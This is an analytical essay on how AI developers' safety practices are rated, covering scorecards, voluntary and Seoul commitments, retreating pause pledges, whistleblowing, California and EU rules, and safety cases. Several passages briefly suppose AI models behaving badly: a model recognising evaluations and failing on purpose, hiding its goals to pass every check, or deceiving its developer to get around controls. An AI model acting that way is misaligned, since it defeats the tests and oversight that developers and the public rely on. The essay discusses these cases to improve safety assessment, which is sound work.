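The evidence behind a SaferAI score can differ greatly from what the score's label suggests. On risk culture, xAI scored 50 per cent, while eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less. The practice Stelling and colleagues cite for xAI is that it may survey employees for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI".

This survey is about the future of AI rather than xAI itself, so an engineer could predict when models will be able to design a virus without saying whether managers listen to bad news. The survey still has some bearing on the company's awareness of risk, because an employee might foresee a danger that managers had overlooked. But to treat it as evidence of a strong risk culture, an outsider would have to assume that xAI runs the survey, that staff answer frankly, and that managers change their plans because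 of the answers. SaferAI's scale requires evidence of partial implementation for a score of 50 per cent, and a survey that xAI may or may not run seems to fall short of that.

NVIDIA scored 75 per cent on escalation, which concerns how a company passes a serious problem up to the people who can deal with it. Stelling and colleagues cite NVIDIA's promise of "regular safety drills" to test its emergency plans. Drills are relevant because they let staff practise raising the alarm. But a promise to hold drills is weaker evidence than a record of drills held, and even that record leaves out how well people performed.

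The same promise also counts towards NVIDIA's 75 per cent for risk culture, the highest score on that criterion. Other evidence counts towards that score too, such as interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. SaferAI has 20 governance criteria, and if they all had the same weight, each would be worth 1.25 points of the overall score. The two scores of 75 per cent would then account for almost 2 of NVIDIA's 16 points. If NVIDIA never held a drill, both scores would be too high, and the rating would not change until someone found out.

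These scores are debatable but not absurd as summaries of what the two companies have written. But a reader could mistake "risk culture: 50%" in a table for a description of the people who work at xAI. The scores may be fair measures of the text but have poor construct validity, meaning that they are poor measures of the properties they are named after. An assessor could improve on them with fairly little effort by asking NVIDIA for the date and scenario of its last drill and a list of what went wrong, and by asking xAI what it changed after its last survey.

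### What to do when a company has published nothing

Raters often find no evidence at all. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the Future of Life Institute's experts had no public reports of whistleblowing, or of retaliation against whistleblowers, to assess. Some experts concluded that there was "not much to evaluate". Others pointed to the lack of reported incidents, which could count slightly in a company's favour. All three companies got an F for governance anyway, but the disagreement matters for any rating that relies on news reports.

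How much a lack of reported retaliation reveals about a company depends on how likely the public would be to hear about it. Suppose that half of all companies retaliate against whistleblowers, and that among companies journalists follow closely, half of those that retaliate are exposed. The absence of reports about such a company then raises the probability that it doesn't retaliate from 50 to 67 per cent. If only one in fifty is exposed among companies that few reporters cover, the probability rises to just 50.5 per cent. So the experts who found little to evaluate were probably closer to the truth about the less scrutinised companies. A rating that counts only known scandals would favour companies whose former staff can't or don't talk to the press.

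Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, deals with missing evidence more systematically. His AI Pluralism Index rates how far the people whom AI affects can influence its goals, safeguards and use. This isn't a safety rating, but his method would suit one. He calculates each score in three ways. If *c* is the share of indicators for which there is evidence (the coverage) and *s* is the average score on those indicators, from 0 to 1, then:

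- counting every unknown as 0 gives *cs*
- leaving the unknowns out gives *s*
- counting every unknown as 1 gives *cs* + (1 − *c*).

Mushkani applies this to each of four areas, which he calls pillars, and averages the results. In his pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 with the unknowns left out, and Anthropic scored 0.20. Coverage was about 40 per cent for OpenAI and 28 per cent for Anthropic. If we assume that coverage was the same in every pillar, OpenAI's score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. OpenAI is ahead on the known facts, but the missing evidence could reverse the order, which the two scores alone don't show.

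Mushkani recommends that buyers use the lowest of the three figures in high-stakes decisions, which gives companies a reason to disclose more. This figure seems right for a hospital choosing between suppliers, but it is less suitable for a researcher who wants to know which company is better, because it treats practices a company hasn't disclosed as if they didn't exist.

The coder still has to make a hard decision about whether a blank counts as 0 or as unknown. Mushkani's scoring guide assigns a 0 when there is no verifiable document and treats other blanks as unknown. Suppose that four indicators with evidence average 0.5 and two more are blank. If the coder marks both blanks as 0 instead of unknown, the middle figure falls from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the evidence about the company is the same.

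To test whether such choices affect the results, Mushkani has a second person code a sample of the indicators and compares the two sets of codes. He also removes one pillar at a time to see whether the ranking changes, and lets anyone publicly challenge a code. These are good checks that other raters could copy, but his paper gives no figure for how well the coders agreed. Even high agreement would show only that the coding was consistent. Mushkani accepts that companies could game his index by publishing documents without changing what they do.

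In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched 21 of Microsoft's public documents for evidence on 16 indicators of how the company helps society cope with failures of AI agents. They did not conclude that Microsoft lacked a practice just because they found no evidence of it, but they thought it less likely to exist than a practice that Microsoft had described. This is reasonable, because a company usually wants credit for what it does.

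Coverage was weakest where a commitment might hurt Microsoft's commercial interests, for example on emergency shutdowns and on remedies for people harmed by its agents. Silence on these subjects is probably more revealing, since a company that had accepted an expensive obligation would have good reason to advertise it. Simons and colleagues leave to future research whether independent coders would reach the same results and whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents. Testing the second would be more valuable because it would compare companies' documents with their incidents.

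### A rating of disclosure itself

Missing evidence is mostly not a problem when the rater wants to measure disclosure itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they reveal about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on society. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41.

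IBM's score of 95 shows that it publishes a lot, but doesn't directly show whether its models are safe. The score also depends on how much work a company puts into the exercise. Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit their own transparency reports, and collected the information themselves for six that didn't. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. Some of the gap between IBM and xAI may therefore reflect how willing each company was to do this work.

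The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two averages don't show how much less companies now disclose, because the researchers changed the criteria (Stanford University, 2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several indicators harder to satisfy. They also added companies, some of which scored very low. Some companies clearly did become less transparent. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy that it used for training, but in 2025 it no longer did. A rater who wants to follow a trend has to keep some questions unchanged, even though this makes it easier for companies to prepare for them.

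### How far the ratings agree

We can be more confident in a conclusion about a company if two raters reach it independently. Five developers appear both in SaferAI's study and in the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. The earlier edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December.

| Developer | SaferAI | Institute, winter 2025 | Institute, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
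| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 |

The usual way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *n* companies and a difference of *d* places for each company, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

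SaferAI ranks Meta third, Google DeepMind fourth and xAI fifth. In winter 2025 the institute ranked Google DeepMind third, xAI fourth and Meta fifth. Meta's rank differs by two places and the other two by one each, so the squared differences add up to 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. By summer 2026, Meta and xAI had swapped places in the institute's ranking. Only Meta and Google DeepMind then had different ranks in the two rankings, by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9.

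Correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 are less impressive than they sound, because five companies can be ranked in only 120 different orders. A random ranking would correlate with the other ranking at 0.7 or higher in 14 of those orders, or about 12 per cent of the time, and at 0.9 or higher in five, or about 4 per cent. The correlations are also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If SaferAI had given Meta 19 per cent instead of 21, its ranking would have matched the institute's summer order perfectly and correlated with the winter order at 0.9. A couple of disputed scores could easily move Meta by two points.

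The rise from 0.7 to 0.9 comes entirely from two companies changing places in one ranking, so it isn't good evidence that the raters are converging. SaferAI's scores are also for older frameworks than the ones the institute's experts read in June 2026, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings.

More seriously, the two ratings aren't independent. For the domain on safety frameworks, the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and based its evidence partly on material that SaferAI supplied. The experts gave their own grades, but if SaferAI's indicators left out something important, or its staff misread a passage, both ratings could contain the same mistake. Agreement between them could then be mistaken for confirmation.

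To check roughly how much this domain matters, we can average the published letter grades for the other five. This gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 1.9, Meta 0.9 and xAI 0.3. The order doesn't change, so the institute's ranking doesn't depend on the criteria it shares with SaferAI.

The other domains also rely largely on company documents, so a developer with a big policy team will tend to do well with any rater who reads what the team writes. The transparency index can help show how large this effect might be, because it measures disclosure rather than safety. Among the same five companies, it puts Anthropic and Google at the top, followed by OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The rank correlation with the institute's summer order is at least 0.7, whichever of the top two comes first. A ranking by disclosure alone therefore matches the institute's ranking about as well as SaferAI's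 does. Safer companies may also be more open, but the agreement between the two safety ratings doesn't show whether they measure safety or openness. Finding out would require comparing them with evidence that companies don't write themselves, such as an independent survey of their staff.

Ratings of the same company can also differ widely. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave it 5 per cent. Both gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at frameworks, and that Meta's contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch also considers other evidence of a company's safety practices.

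Both scores for Meta could be right, because they measure different things. SaferAI's is more useful to an investor worried about whether Meta has promised enough to satisfy a regulator, while a wider scorecard is more useful to one who wants to know what Meta does about safety more broadly. Averaging the two scores to get 13 per cent would not help either investor.

### The case for rating companies anyway

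Raters have good replies to some of these criticisms. Without ratings, a journalist or pension fund would have to read over a hundred pages of safety frameworks, and even more of other documents, to compare a dozen companies. Most would probably rely on reputation or advertising instead. A rating with published criteria is at least open to challenge, and a company can see which gaps to fill. SaferAI found that a company that copied all the best existing commitments would score 54 per cent, which shows that companies could promise much more than they do now without inventing new commitments. It also makes it harder for a developer to argue that a commitment is impractical when a competitor has already made it.

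Public pressure from ratings may also lead companies to change. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Kulp (2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*) that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, citing Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he says the institute's survey is affecting discussions inside companies, and points out that more than half of them now answer it.

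Tegmark has an obvious interest in believing this, and the survey figures are less encouraging than he suggests. Five of eight companies answered in winter 2025, and five of nine in summer 2026. Meta took part for the first time in that period, but xAI dropped out. Companies also get credit in the index for answering, so a response may show more concern for the grade than for safety.

The transparency index provides better evidence that ratings can have an effect. Wan and colleagues report that when researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, every company they had also assessed in 2023 published something new. On average, companies released new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Outsiders could therefore learn more, even if some of the information was easy to provide. This doesn't show whether a similar request would make a company delay a dangerous release, since a company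 would give up much more by delaying than by answering a question.

Some companies and commentators object to who does the rating. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its panel share its concerns. A strict panel would tend to lower every company's grades, which needn't change their order. But companies also gain marks on some indicators by agreeing with the institute. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, for which the institute gathered signatures. Another is whether its leaders speak publicly about extreme risks. If the head of a careful company sincerely thought these risks were exaggerated and said so, the company would lose marks. Readers who don't share the institute's views can reduce this problem by looking at the domain grades instead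 of the overall score.

Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which customers can download and modify. It argues that these customers can add the safety controls that suit them, and that outsiders can examine such models more freely. The complaint has some merit, since the index gives credit for preventing users from removing a model's safeguards, which is much harder once anyone can download the model. But Mistral also hadn't published a safety framework or answered the survey. Releasing open-weight models doesn't explain either omission, because Meta had released them too and still published a framework and answered the survey.

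Raters can be most useful when a company changes its promises. Few people would notice if a developer replaced "will" with "may" on page 9 of a policy, but a rater who scored the old version has a reason to compare it with the new one. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, while the next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered its score. The company may have kept all three councils, and its decisions may be as careful as before, but outsiders can no longer ask whether a particular council approved a release. SaferAI could identify the change without access to the company because both versions are public.

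## Whether AI developers do what they signed

A rater who scores a company's promises still has to find out whether the company keeps them. One way is to compare what the company signed with what it did a year or two later. AI developers have been signing public commitments since 2023, so outsiders can now check some of them.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test new models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

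Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores; the team then settled the rest. If the two had awarded the same share of points at random, they would have agreed about half the time, so the wording of the commitments evidently left a lot of room for interpretation.

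The average score was 53 per cent, meaning there was public evidence that companies had done about half of what they had signed up to do. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored nothing. (The paper's detailed results put the average at 23 per cent, because they give Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.)

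A company can score zero because it didn't do something, or because it did it and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report to the public, and companies have good reason not to tell thieves how they guard their weights. The score would be 17 per cent if 17 per cent of companies protected their weights and all of them said so, or if 85 per cent did and one in five of those said so. Still, at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

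High scores also need careful interpretation. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 per cent, but companies that didn't make audio or images also got the points. Every company reported what its models can do, but these reports also advertise the models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. They gave credit for steps towards a goal even when a company's other conduct worked against it.

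The study can't show what signing changed, because it includes no companies that didn't sign and no scores from before July 2023. King and Lenox had both kinds of data for the chemical industry's pledge, and found that members improved no faster than other firms. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, an early signature is still useful to a customer choosing a supplier, but a government shouldn't expect that asking the other companies to sign will make them equally careful.

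Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did to meet it. For many of the zero scores, this would show whether the company did nothing or just didn't disclose what it did. The reports would be less reliable on what companies would have done without the commitment, since the companies would be judging that themselves.

### The Seoul commitments

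At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and several more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a promise that is much easier to check than one to protect children.

Stelling and colleagues counted twelve signatories that had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM and Samsung, two of the original 16, appear in neither group. Depending on those two, between 12 and 14 of these 20 companies (60 to 70 per cent) had kept the promise.

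Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give a framework to the European AI Office, so it may have written one that the public can't read.

Among the nine companies in the institute's index, five of the seven Seoul signatories have published a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, has. This suggests that signing helps to predict publication. But nine companies is a very small sample, and Anthropic had already published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before it signed at Seoul.

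xAI's record shows how little it can mean that a company has both signed and published. xAI signed in Seoul and published a draft framework in February 2025. Its framework included a commitment to share the results of its model evaluations. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

The draft had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. In August xAI published the final version without the thresholds. It also dropped the draft's commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards, and it says xAI "may" notify law enforcement in an emergency, whereas the draft had committed xAI to doing so "immediately". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though xAI's internal practice may not have become weaker.

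Checking whether a new model comes with a model card takes a few minutes, so evidence about what developers do can be as quick to gather as evidence about what they signed. It can also be much stronger, if careful developers seldom leave out a promised card and careless ones often do. Outsiders could find out how often each developer breaks such promises by listing dated promises and recording what happened to each.

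### Promises to pause

A developer gives up little by publishing a model card. If it stopped work on a model while competitors continued, it could lose its place in the market, so a promise to stop would be much better evidence of its priorities than a model card, provided the company would keep that promise.

In 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

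By May 2025, the promise had an important exception. Stelling and colleagues quote that year's version, in which Anthropic says it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the total risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry. The Future of Life Institute points out that these include the decision to consider a pause, and that Anthropic doesn't commit to following them alone. The company also added a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Anthropic (2026) says the new version is meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

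Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (Firstpost) reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

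The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them have concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Anyone who relied on Anthropic's 2023 promise to predict what it would do in 2026 was mistaken, even if the new policy is wiser. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do more harm than good. That depends on whether its rivals would be less careful if they took the lead, and whether any of them would have followed its example. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise.

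A company breaks a promise to pause if it carries on after the conditions for a pause are met, which is different from withdrawing the promise. Anthropic announced that it was changing the conditions and explained why at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic deserves credit for its openness, but for an outsider who was counting on a pause, the result is much the same as if it had broken the promise.

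Companies are also most likely to withdraw promises to pause when those promises matter most. A company might have a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing its promise in a year when a pause is a distant prospect, and a 50 per cent chance in a year when it would soon have to pause. Observers who have only seen years of the first kind will think the promise about 95 per cent reliable, but the company will keep it only half the time when a pause is near.

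The other leading developers have moved in the same direction. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework adds a provision, absent from version 2.0, that lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. The new version also removes a useful number from a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research. The earlier threshold gave the example of twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the new one refers only to "historical rates". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments.

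The same reviewers found that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, and that Meta has also backed away from its commitment to pause. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. In the Meta framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable a dangerous scenario, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's might not have reached it.

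The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all four companies belong, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when others use weaker safeguards. This is a fair point, but safeguards that depend on what competitors do can weaken step by step without any developer deciding on the total increase in risk. If two developers take turns allowing themselves 10 per cent more risk than the other currently takes, the risk they accept will more than double after eight steps.

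In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these positions all depend on several companies in several countries stopping together on terms everyone can verify, and that nobody has defined what would trigger a pause. The statements are therefore very weak evidence of what any one company would do alone, though they may be more honest than an unconditional promise the company wouldn't keep.

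Outsiders should also note which version of a policy they are relying on. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months.

### Whistleblowing policies and whistleblowers

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, each out of 10, and separately collects public evidence of how companies have treated staff who spoke up. The table compares the two for the five developers with the highest-scoring policies. It also gives the score for one of the criteria, whether a company explicitly says that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent staff from reporting safety problems.

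| Developer | Policy overall | Limits on such agreements | Reported treatment of critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 9 | No known case of retaliation since mid-2025 |
| Google | 5.6 | 9 | Former staff allege retaliation |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 7 | Alleged link between an executive's dissent and her dismissal |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | Enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |
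| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | Anonymous leak about a staff data project, with no retaliation reported |

Meta is the clearest case. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote *Careless People*, a memoir critical of the company. Meta argued that she had violated a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left, and obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The dispute isn't about AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta considering speaking publicly would surely take note of it.

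Nobody could have foreseen this from Meta's overall score, which is not far below OpenAI's. Meta's zero for limits on such agreements was a much better clue. This is a reason to look at the part of a policy that bears on the question, although with 29 points to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits a known case.

The evidence about Google and OpenAI is less certain. A Google DeepMind engineer claims that Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, and Google disputes his claim. OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, but said the reason was sexual discrimination by the executive. A Google sales employee alleged that the company retaliated against her for reporting a manager, and a judge dismissed all her claims. An assessor who treated every allegation as fact would have counted her case against Google.

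Larger companies will also have more allegations and more public critics, whatever their culture. Google and Meta could look worse than Anthropic on a simple count of allegations even if all three treated their staff equally well.

Mild retaliation may never become public. One insider told AIWI that using the official channels would probably lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A company could look for such consequences by following what happens to people after they report, but all nine developers in the institute's index score zero for monitoring retaliation after an investigation ends.

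All nine also score zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. Such figures could be informative. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms, which found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. If this holds for AI developers, a company that discloses a large number of internal reports may deserve more trust than one that discloses none. Publishing such figures also seems practical, since 54 per cent of the 70 Dutch companies in another study AIWI cites published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

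### When the law requires a policy

Publishing a safety framework is no longer voluntary for large AI developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that California's SB 53 requires one from every developer that has used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law also requires these developers to let staff who work on risk report serious dangers anonymously, and to give those who do so monthly updates on the investigation.

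When the law requires developers to publish a safety framework, having one is very weak evidence that a company is careful, because careless developers have to publish one too. A missing framework would still be a bad sign, since it would suggest that the company was breaking the law.

Whistleblowing policies are also weaker evidence when the law requires them. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a process for staff to report catastrophic risks and breaches of its framework, anonymously if they wished. California law already requires much of this, so the announcement is weak evidence about Meta's attitude to critics.

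However, a company's written framework can become better evidence. Under SB 53, a developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can also break the law, and employees in California who report such a breach to the authorities have legal protection from retaliation. A company that writes "we will have outsiders test every model before release" therefore takes a legal risk that it didn't take when it signed the White House commitments.

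The fine is small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for this part of the law to apply, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. A developer that expected to lose weeks of sales by delaying a launch might find it cheaper to pay the fine. The larger deterrent is probably that a violation could become public, backed by an employee's evidence.

Penalties also give companies a reason to write vaguely, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. An outsider should therefore give more credit than before to specific promises and less to long documents.

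It also matters which document the law covers. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy and first published in December 2025, which describes how it will meet the California and EU rules on reporting incidents. Stelling and colleagues found the voluntary policy more comprehensive. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not carry the same penalty, so an investor who wants to rely on a promise should check which document it appears in.

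Companies that don't sign the EU's code of practice, such as Meta, still have to show by other means that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Because signing is partly a choice about how to comply, a missing signature is weaker evidence of carelessness than it would be for a purely voluntary pledge. Under the code, companies should normally have independent outsiders evaluate each new advanced model. Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

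Both sets of rules also require companies to report incidents. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Some incidents count even if nobody is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The EU code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will set a usual deadline of 72 hours.

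These duties go further than some developers' own policies. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI indicated that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Google DeepMind says only that it aims to share information with governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety.

Penalties for failing to report incidents could make the number of reports much more informative. A careful developer that has five incidents a year and reports 80 per cent of them would report four, while a careless one that has 15 and reports 20 per cent would report three, so the careful one would look worse. If the threat of a fine made the careless developer report 60 per cent, it would report nine and correctly look worse than the careful one.

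Companies send these reports to government offices, so the public won't automatically see them. Because the most serious incidents are rare, a year without any reports will be weak evidence of safety. The public would learn far more if a former employee or a journalist uncovered an incident that a company was legally required to report but hadn't.

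## Safety cases and reviews from inside

In some dangerous industries, a company has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A clean record isn't enough. British regulators have long required safety cases for offshore oil platforms and nuclear sites.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim about the system, such as "releasing this model won't noticeably raise the risk of a serious cyberattack". Its writers divide that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and a checklist of indicators leaves it out.

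*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines how to make a claim of this kind. A developer describes how an attacker might use the model, picks test tasks that stand in for the steps of the attack, and argues that a model that fails the tasks couldn't help much with a real attack. For example, if the model fails to break into a test network, the developer still has to show that the network resembles real targets and that the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

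This is an inability argument, because it rests on what the model can't do. Stelling and colleagues describe two others that developers of advanced AI typically use. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model could cause it, and in an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

Engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. News that criminals have already used the model in an attack would contradict the safety case's claim. If the model recognised the test and failed on purpose, the claim might still be true, but the test result would no longer support it. Safety case writers should record each defeater and either answer it with more evidence or narrow the claim. If they can do neither, they should say so, because whoever approves the release needs to know what doubt remains.

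Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same structure. Its section on misalignment, which means an AI pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, rests on eight claims and ends with a list of limitations. One is that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. That would be a defeater for many of the tests in which a model behaved well.

### How sure to be

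Anthropic mostly expresses its confidence in words. Its third claim is that undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support this, based on earlier models, adversarially designed training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic concludes "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two, so "very unlikely" depends on combining them.

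Suppose the chance of such misalignment, based on experience with earlier models, is 10 per cent, and each of the other three lines of evidence halves the odds. If the three are independent, the chance falls to about 1.4 per cent. But a model that is good enough at hiding its goals might pass every check because of that one skill. If the three lines of evidence therefore count as only one, the chance falls only to about 5 per cent.

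The opposite problem arises when a conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, as when someone infers from a whistleblowing policy that staff can safely speak up. Even if each of five subclaims has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75 per cent.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument that an AI system lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. They found this difficult, although the attempt helped to improve the safety case. One difficulty is that nobody has a record of how often claims rated at 95 per cent in past AI safety cases turned out to be true. Rating each subclaim also doesn't account for dangers the writers overlooked. Anthropic separately claims that its list of threats is sufficient, which is probably among the hardest claims to support.

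### The model and the people who tested it

A score on a hacking test is evidence about a model, while a drill record or a staff survey is evidence about the organisation that built it. Inability and alignment arguments rely mainly on evidence about the model. A control argument needs both kinds, because a program that flags suspicious behaviour is of little use unless somebody reads its alerts and acts on them.

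Evidence about the organisation also affects how far we can trust its test results. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 10 per cent. A pass is nine times as likely from the safe model. But if the team quietly runs the test up to five times, stopping at the first pass and reporting only that, a dangerous model has a 41 per cent chance of passing, and a reported pass is only about 2.4 times as likely from the safe model. The published result looks the same in both cases, so a reader needs some reason to believe the team would have reported a failure.

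Campos and colleagues recommend three arrangements: a named person responsible for each risk, a board that oversees senior managers' decisions about risk, and auditors who are protected from their colleagues' pressure. Few developers promise much of this. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve safety frameworks and gave seven of them a zero for internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Some of these companies may have auditors whom their frameworks don't mention, but a safety case that relies on auditors' work should mention them.

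The two kinds of evidence also go out of date differently. A test result remains true of the model version the team tested, but a drill record loses value as staff leave, even if the model hasn't changed.

### What a drill record can support

Suppose an AI developer claims "serious incidents will be contained" and cites a record of a successful drill. The claim is too vague to test, so the developer should first replace it with a specific one, such as "If a model gains access to another organisation's computers, the staff on duty will cut it off within 30 minutes, at any hour." The drill record supports this version only if the developer can also show several other things.

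| What the developer must show | Evidence that would help | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario was realistic | A script based on a real incident or close call | The script assumed that the shutdown tool worked, but a real incident could disable it |
| Staff had no advance notice | A record of when each person first heard about the drill | A calendar invitation sent the week before |
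| The people who took part were those who would be on duty | The duty roster for that hour, compared with the attendance list | Managers picked their best engineers |
| The company corrected what went wrong | A later drill that repeated the step that failed | Someone marked the problem as fixed without testing it again |

Even a developer that shows all four has left out a step, because somebody has to notice the incident. In a drill, the organiser usually starts the clock by announcing an emergency. A real incident may start with a line in a log that nobody reads for a week. The developer could test for this by planting signs of a fake intrusion and timing how long staff take to find them. (Nuclear plants' drill scores, which are much more rigorous than a bare record, also cover only part of an emergency.)

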